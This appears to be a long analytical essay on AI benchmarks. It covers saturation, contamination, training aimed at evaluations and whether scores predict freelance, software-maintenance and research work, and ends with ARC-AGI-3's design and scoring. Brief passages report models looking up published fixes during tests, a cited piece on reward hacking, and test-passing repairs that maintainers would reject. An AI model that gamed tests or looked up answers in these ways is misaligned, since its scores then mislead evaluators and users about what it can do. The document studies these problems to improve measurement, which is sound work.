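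The index measures how tightly the leading systems bunch together, not how close they are to a perfect score. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. If the best system scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the index is 0.70. If they score 32% and 30%, it is 0.91, so a test on which every system does badly can be rated more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching at low scores stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish it from mastery. Their count therefore covers benchmarks that no longer separate the best systems, whether or not any system has mastered them. The count also depends on their settings. When they tried other reasonable settings, between 52% and 82% of the benchmarks moved to a different one of their five categories, though the order from least to most saturated stayed much the same.

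They tested several suspected causes:

- *Age.* About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against about 55% of those more than five years old. On its own this trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they considered all the properties together.
- *Size.* Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula: with a million questions instead of 10,000, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.03 instead of 0.70.
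- *Public questions.* Benchmarks with public test questions were no more saturated than those with private ones.
- *Expert authors.* Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age.
- *Popularity.* Once they allowed for age, the number of citations made no significant difference.

The result on public questions is some evidence against the view that leaked answers explain most high scores. If they did, benchmarks with private questions should have taken longer to saturate. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference. Developers can also prepare for private questions by practising on similar ones.

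The link between expert authorship and slower saturation is also uncertain, because benchmarks by different kinds of author differed in age. Even if the link is real, experts may write harder questions, which would delay saturation whether it comes from preparation or growing ability. A benchmark's age doesn't separate the two explanations either. An older benchmark has had more time to leak and more developers working on it, but models have also had longer to improve since its difficulty was set.

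### What a new test of the same kind would show

A more direct approach is to write new questions of the same kind and test the same systems on them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes two sources of inflated scores: contamination and "biased overtraining", or excessive practice on the type of task that a test uses. If growing ability is added as a third possible source of a high score, the predictions are as follows.

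| Source of the high score | New questions of the same kind | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Large drop, and a different ranking if some systems had seen more than others | Low scores |
| Practice on that kind of task | Little or no drop | Low scores |
| General ability | Little or no drop | High scores |

New questions can expose contamination, but they can't show whether a high score comes from practice or general ability. Scores may also drop only because the new questions are harder, so it matters whether every system's score drops by a similar amount.

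In the best-known retest, Recht and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones, so the most accurate systems lost the least. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, those systems should have lost the most, since their designers had learned from all the earlier results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been selected, which left under 4 points of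 nearly 12 unexplained.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 after studying more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Entrants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on a second part, which the organizers use only once. Both parts usually come from the same source, so neither should be harder. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had a strong incentive to tune their systems to the visible scores.

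Those systems learned from fixed collections of examples. Contamination is a much greater risk for language models because they learn from text gathered across the internet, where people publish tests and their answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) checked for it with GSM1k, a newly commissioned set of questions that matched GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, in style and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time lost little. Harder questions alone can't explain why the drops differed so much.

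### Newer retests

Results for the models of 2026 are also mixed. Anthropic found that most of the questions in CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers, were in its training text, and its researchers rewrote 100 of them. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, every model scored slightly higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. So the leaked questions had made little difference, at least on that test. Anthropic withheld its score on another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of the images had leaked into the training data and equivalent ones would be hard to make.

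The software company Datacurve wrote a new programming test, DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 long tasks written from scratch, with hand-written programs that check how the finished software behaves. VentureBeat reported the first results in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none. VentureBeat took Haiku's drop as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated some models' scores. But a weak model could also fail every task on a harder test without having seen any answers to the easier one.

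MaxxBench allows a closer comparison by making small changes to 89 of the DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names, and adjusting the grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran both versions with the same harness.

| Share of tasks solved | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Modified tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

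Within about six months of DeepSWE's first results, small changes to its tasks could considerably lower the scores of two models, both from Chinese companies. Some of the drop may have come from the extra requirements making the tasks harder. The better model stayed ahead, though a ranking of two can't show much. Each model also kept more than 80% of its original score, which would not have happened if it had only memorized solutions.

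### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each one, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers repaired it. The model has to write a repair that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

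When progress slowed in the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working repair that used another name failed.
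- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for things the description never mentioned. One described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

To look for contamination, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem, adapting its approach as it went. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact new rule for valid usernames from only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

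These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the suite, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which means it failed only about 30 problems and must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have remembered the official repairs, or guessed the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code. Or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic; Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. To check for memorization, Anthropic removed problems whose solutions looked memorized and recalculated the scores. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over older models however strict the filter was. But one of Anthropic's own models judged which solutions looked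 memorized, and the lead doesn't show how high Mythos Preview would score without memorization.

The tests could also be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that added tests to half of the 500 problems and rejected about a fifth of the repairs examined. The top five systems lost 14.56 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Unlike on ImageNet, the order of the leading systems depended heavily on the details of the test.

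OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. In July it withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so if the estimate is right, it passed at least a third of the broken ones, in some cases perhaps because the tests were too lax. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the programming software company Cursor, reports that scores fell sharply once models could no longer look up the published fixes during the test.

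### How far test questions have spread

Most of the evidence above concerns finished products. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained further for particular uses. The testers give a model a few solved questions and one to answer, then let it keep writing after its answer. If it writes out other questions from the same test with their official answers, it has almost certainly trained on them.

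ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and for 80% of GSM8K. It copied the misspelling "examble" from one of the exercises. The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

| Base model | Original average | With no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
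| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is too harsh because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without seeing them. It is also too lenient because it counts a leak only if the model reproduces both the question and the official answer almost exactly. For example, ERNIE's measured leakage was only 6% on HumanEval+, which has the same exercises as HumanEval but more tests and different official solutions. Neither error changes the result for the last two models, which lost less than 1.5 points each. They could score well on these tests almost entirely without leaked answers.

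The paper found subtler signs in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which sometimes stated requirements that existed only in the hidden tests of another programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests would check. Music textbooks give fairly standard ranges, so it could have guessed these. But it stated such requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor did so on only one. In an earlier experiment, which the paper partly repeats, Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

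### Training built around evaluations

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. After a language model has learned from text, companies train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training a model this way on a benchmark's practice questions gave nearly the same score as training it directly on the test questions. Keeping the test questions out of the training data therefore removes less of the advantage than one might expect.

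Companies now buy this kind of practice. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading, to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Benchmarks and training also tend to cover the same subjects at the same time. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* presents each period's popular benchmarks as reflecting how companies were training their models, from conversation in 2022 to long office tasks now.

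Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks this may explain why models do so well on difficult tests and then make basic mistakes. In an interview published in November 2025 by Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he gave the example of a programming model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, and fixes the second by bringing back the first. His explanation has two parts:

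1. The first stage of training uses nearly all the available text, so nobody has to choose what to include. For reinforcement learning, people must choose the tasks, and because they want good scores on release, they "take inspiration from the evals".
2. Models generalize much worse than people, so what they learn from those tasks doesn't carry over well to others.

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student's success came from something other than practice. He thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so.

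Both parts of the explanation are necessary. If models generalized as well as people, practising for tests would do little harm, because skill at competitive programming would also make a model a better programmer in other ways. For the first part, Sutskever relied on what he had heard from inside other companies, and he said the influence of the tests was probably inadvertent. For the second, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study by Shibaev and colleagues in which training aimed at one programming benchmark improved results on others only to a limited extent.

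Preparation for a benchmark can happen without any special training. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that researchers keep the techniques that improve scores on popular benchmarks, so their methods gradually come to suit those benchmarks, as happens when they reuse a held-out set. ImageNet was open to the same process for years and suffered little from it. Developers of language models have many more ways to aim at a test, because they can also choose the training tasks.

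### How much of the rise each explanation can carry

Contamination is too small to account for most of the rise. In whole-suite measurements, correcting for it lowers scores by between zero and about 17 points. Modifying the DeepSWE tasks lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, though other kinds of preparation may explain part of that drop. SWE-bench Pro scores rose by 57 points in eight months, so subtracting 17 would still leave a rise of 40, although looking up published repairs may have inflated those scores further. There has been no comparable retest of the 92-point rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. That result calls for some caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though it agreed not to train on them.

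Contamination matters much more for comparisons. The four base models scored within about 7 points of each other, and correcting one score by 17 points reversed the ranking. Leading systems score close together on any saturated benchmark, so leaked questions or faulty tests can easily decide which comes first.

The rest of the rise is real improvement on the kinds of task in the benchmarks, but retests of the same kind can't show how much of it comes from practice and how much from growth in general ability. Practice probably accounts for a large share of the improvement in programming, where companies pay for practice, automatic grading is easy, and training for one benchmark has helped only a little with others. It is a less convincing explanation for the gains on the language suites that systems mastered in 2019 and 2021. Those systems did train on examples of each task, but so could older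 systems, which scored much lower. Unlike the older ones, the newer systems had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which improved their results on many tasks at once.

Those who see breadth as evidence of general ability could point out that the same models now lead in programming, mathematics and question answering, and that preparing for each subject separately would be expensive, but the companies involved can afford a great deal of preparation. A better sign of growing general ability would be that models need less practice to master each new kind of test. This is close to what Chollet proposes measuring, but outsiders can't check it from the scores because developers rarely publish how much practice went into them.

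## Do benchmark scores predict results on new kinds of work?

Outsiders can check whether a benchmark score predicts results on work unlike anything in the benchmark, even though they can't see how much practice went into the score.

### One number for many benchmarks

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A score in one subject therefore predicts results in other subjects nearly as well as it predicts results in its own.

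Because scores agree this closely, Epoch AI can combine results from 41 benchmarks into one rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

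The formula can predict scores that nobody has measured. Suppose testers try two older models on a new benchmark. One has a capability of 2.0 and scores 10%, and the other has a capability of 2.3 and scores 30%. These scores imply that the benchmark has a slope of 4.5 and a difficulty of about 2.49, so GPT-5 should score about 67%. If it scored only 30%, a single number would not be enough to describe what these models can do.

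Principal component analysis is another way to look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures most of what remains, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 models. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

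Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis with newer and more varied benchmarks and finds that the first component accounts for only about half the variation. The second is much smaller and hard to distinguish from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two other analyses, one that found a single factor and one that found three, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the set of models that researchers test.

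### What the general factor could be

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one.

An invented example shows how the second situation produces a general factor. A company sells a program made up of a chess engine, a translator and a tax calculator, written by three teams that share no code. Each year it releases a new version in which all three are better. The versions then rank in the same order on all three tasks, so every rank correlation is 1. One factor therefore accounts for nearly all the differences between versions, even though none of them can do a fourth task.

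Something similar could happen with language models, because newer ones have had more computing power, more text and more training of every kind. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training. Epoch AI warns that release dates have a large effect on its correlations. For one test, its data range from a small 2019 model to a leading 2025 model, and those two would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Scores on different benchmarks might correlate much less among models released within a year or so of each other.

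The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which excludes most specialized programs. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low rating on its index despite being very capable in its own field. The factor would probably be much weaker if the sample included chess engines and speech recognizers.

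A general factor, even a strong one, describes only the differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much a model can do. If all 179 models scored zero at managing a building site, that task would add no variation, and the first component could still account for nearly all the variation in the other tasks. The general factor in people's test scores has the same limitation, but everyone who takes those tests can also learn to cook, drive and make friends. We can't assume that language models have a similar shared background.

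Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent account. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the money developers spend on specialized training data may be better evidence. Neither piece of evidence rules out a good deal of transfer. If the contingent account is right, models could keep improving at many tasks, but only while developers keep paying for each improvement.

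### Predictions that could have failed

A general factor is more convincing if it predicts results that weren't used to find it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability ratings with time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the hardest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. The ratings accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, the suite of software repairs, predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. So a broad index predicted better than a narrow test on a similar subject. But ratings and time horizons both rise with release date, so the date alone might have predicted much of the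 variation.

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict agents' results from simpler tests of knowledge, reasoning and short programming exercises:

1. They calculated each model's three main components from its scores on the simple tests.
2. They set aside the strongest tenth of the models, including GPT-4.
3. They used the remaining models to work out how scores on two collections of agent tasks depended on the components.
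4. They applied the result to the models they had set aside.

The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, even though it was well ahead of the models used for the fitting. Programming scores contributed a lot to these predictions. These results are evidence that ability at short exercises carries over to longer tasks. However, step 3 needs other models' results on the agent tasks, so the method cannot predict how a model will do on a task that no model has tried.

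In May 2024 they also published formulas for predicting future models' results. Four months later they checked these against 20 newer models and reported that the forecasts held up on tasks such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. Publishing the formulas first protects against choosing one to fit the answers, but the newer models were again tested on the same tasks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting results on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding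 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and 15 models answered them. For each of the 15, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right.

The score for the predictions is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

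| Questions the program had to predict | Average result |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks it had trained on | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks it had not trained on | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not trained on | 0.75 |

The drop to 0.75 came mostly from models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to gaps in their data, including too few questions hard enough for the best models.

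This method avoids one weakness of the general factor, because each model's profile depends only on its own answers, not on which other models are in the sample. The results also count against the idea that models are collections of separate solvers. If they were, success on a new benchmark would depend on whether someone had written a solver for it, and ratings of reasoning or knowledge would do little to predict it.

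But the benchmarks in the last row were new only to the statistical program, and developers could have prepared their models for all 20. Accurate predictions also don't show that a model has general ability, since a calculator's successes and failures are very easy to predict. And few of the questions required a model to act over many steps, so the results give little evidence about longer work.

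### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis, each with a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished product. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours, and all 240 together were worth about $144,000. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Most of the projects are private, to keep them out of training data.

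The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although it had scored a little under 60% on Hendrycks's ten-domain battery. Nearly half of the agents' products were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about a sixth included corrupt or unusable files. One agent made an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. The successes were mainly in sound editing, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

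Part of the gap between these scores comes from how they are calculated. Each benchmark question is scored separately, but a project fails if any important part is unacceptable. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, it completes about 1% of projects. At 90% it completes about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. An agent with a low completion rate can therefore still be quite capable, and modest improvements can raise that rate quickly.

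The completion rate has since risen sharply. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the newest results about eight months after the index came out.

| Agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* still counts a project as a success only if human evaluators judge the work at least as good as a paid professional's. So this gap has narrowed, although Fable 5 failed about five in six projects, and the figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

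Benchmark scores have thus been a better guide to which models do best at this work than to how much of it they can do. In 2025 newer models generally produced better work than older ones in side-by-side comparisons, even when no client would have accepted either model's work. GPT-5's benchmark scores alone gave little reason to expect its 1.7% result.

Improvement on work tasks also seems broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI results on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found that models had improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This suggests general improvement, but they chose text tasks suited to language models, which are also the tasks developers have most reason to train models on.

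The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do those jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go with real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

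### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) studied whether the people who maintain the software in SWE-bench Verified would accept the repairs that pass its tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three of the suite's projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. The researchers also included repairs written by people as a baseline, because maintainers sometimes reject good work.

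After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. LeadDev reports that the share ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model. A model that passes the tests on 60% of the problems might therefore produce acceptable repairs for only about 30%. According to a summary on daily.dev, maintainers rejected repairs because the code was poor, because they damaged other parts of the program, or because they did not do what they should.

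This gap arose because the tests measured only part of what a maintainer wants. A lack of transfer can't explain it, because the maintainers looked at the same problems as the benchmark. So a score can overstate a model's usefulness even on the benchmark's own task.

METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do, because the agents could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would. The study also covers only agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to the daily.dev summary, acceptable repairs may have increased more slowly than benchmark scores, though this is a weaker finding. If so, the gap between the two was widening during that period. A comparable review of the 2026 models would show whether it is still widening.

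### Research without a known answer

In benchmarks of AI research, an agent usually has to improve a number, such as the accuracy of a small model, and a program checks the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no such check. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

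They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well, searching the literature, repairing faults in rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. The original researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and wrote papers about why nothing had worked. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Automated reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications instead of starting over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

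A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, had much the same result. The model found a better dataset but used its budget too quickly, whereas the first attempt used it too slowly.

The evidence is limited. The study covered only two questions, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research. The agents' failure also isn't evidence that they lack the general intelligence most people have, since few people could write an acceptable conference paper in six days. But it does show that skill at research engineering didn't predict skill at research. In an earlier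 experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app, a task with a much clearer goal.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail about half the time, so the rejections are little evidence for or against the forecast. The engineering forecasts were clearly wrong. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed all but one. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers, which could show whether this gap is narrowing.

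### A forecast made before the test

Ruan and colleagues registered forecasts for new models on old tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues recorded people's guesses about a new task. A more decisive test would use benchmark scores to make the forecasts, and publish them before any of the newer models had tried a new kind of work. It could go as follows:

1. Testers choose a kind of work that no benchmark covers and write the tasks after developers have finished training the models.
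2. They promise to publish the results whatever happens. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would distort the record.
3. They try the tasks on a few older models to estimate the difficulty, as in the example with GPT-5.
4. Forecasters publish two predictions for each newer model, one based on its general rating and the other only on its release date.
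5. Testers run the newer models and compare the errors of the two predictions.

If the general rating predicted results accurately on several unrelated kinds of work, and clearly better than the release date did, the general factor would be more than a by-product of developers improving everything at once. If the newest models fell far short of the predictions, and caught up only after developers began to train for the new work, the contingent account would be right. A result in between would show roughly how much ability carries over. The scales by Zhou and colleagues could make step 3 unnecessary, because they estimate how demanding a question is without anyone having to try it.

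Epoch AI suggests a similar test and points out the main obstacle. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so it is hard to say which kinds of work are unusual for a model. Testers can reduce the problem by inventing tasks, as ARC Prize did with the games in ARC-AGI-3.

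## Do hidden tasks remove the problem? ARC-AGI-3 and private test sets

Developers can't store the answer to a task they can't see, but they can still practise on tasks of the same type. The meaning of a high score on hidden tasks therefore depends on how closely those tasks resemble the ones developers could practise on.

### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

Teams can prepare for a type of puzzle without seeing the test puzzles, as they did for the first two sets of ARC puzzles. In 2020, 913 teams competed to solve hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program solved about 20% by trying combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA won the competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using a small model that had trained on artificial puzzles and trained further during the test.

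Large companies can do this on a much bigger scale. ARC Prize describes a loop in which:

1. a model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones;
2. the model tries to solve them;
3. a program checks the solutions;
4. the developers train the model on the reasoning it produced, and start again.

After a model has practised on millions of puzzles, most hidden ones will be close to one it has practised, as in Chollet's nearest-neighbour table. ARC Prize believes this happened to both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's number code, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had probably seen ARC material in training, but hundreds of the puzzles had been public for years, so this is weak evidence that it had practised on millions of imitations.

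ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks have to differ in kind from the public ones, and designed ARC-AGI-3 accordingly.

### What an environment is

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ARC Prize calls environments, have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. One game is a maze with guards and patrols. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic moves, while later levels combine what the player has learned.

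ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier and leave out much of what happens in the hidden ones, so practising on them should help less than practising on public ARC puzzles did.

The designers also checked whether games were too similar by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule is lenient. Suppose two games each need a 1,000-line solver, and the solvers share 800 lines. A joint solver then needs 1,200 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 2,000, so the games count as different even though most of the work on one carries over to the other.

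Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve every game therefore means that some people can, not necessarily most.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A system's score on level $l$ is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions it took and $h_l$ is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A system that needs 100 actions where that person needs 10 scores 1%. Doing better than people earns a small bonus, up to a limit, and an unfinished level scores zero.

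Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, the score is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

A cap prevents the bonuses from making up for unfinished levels. The final score is the average over all the games.

For a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people, scores 25% on each and about 7% for the game (6/21 of 25%). A system can therefore complete half the levels and still score very low. The human baseline is also demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

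The score counts only actions inside the game, not thinking between moves or practice before the test. Chollet's 2019 formula would count prior knowledge and experience against a system, but under this rule a model that had practised on ten thousand similar games would score the same as one that had never seen any, if both took the same number of actions. The score therefore measures how efficiently a system learns something new only if testers can exclude systems specially prepared for the test.

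### Why the leaderboard discounts targeting

ARC Prize distinguishes between preparing a system for particular games and preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 in general. To demonstrate the first kind, it published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. For this reason, it never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. Hiding the games prevents the first kind of preparation but not the second, in which developers train a system on imitation games or write strategies into the harness.

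The official leaderboard is meant to help the public judge how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, which ARC Prize understands as developer-aware generalization. ARC Prize therefore tries to discount gains from either kind of preparation. It wants AI models to take the test as a person would who walked into the testing centre without having heard of the games. In the first tests, it gave every model the same short prompt, which told it to win the game and reply with an action, and provided no tools.

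| Model, at release in March 2026 | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

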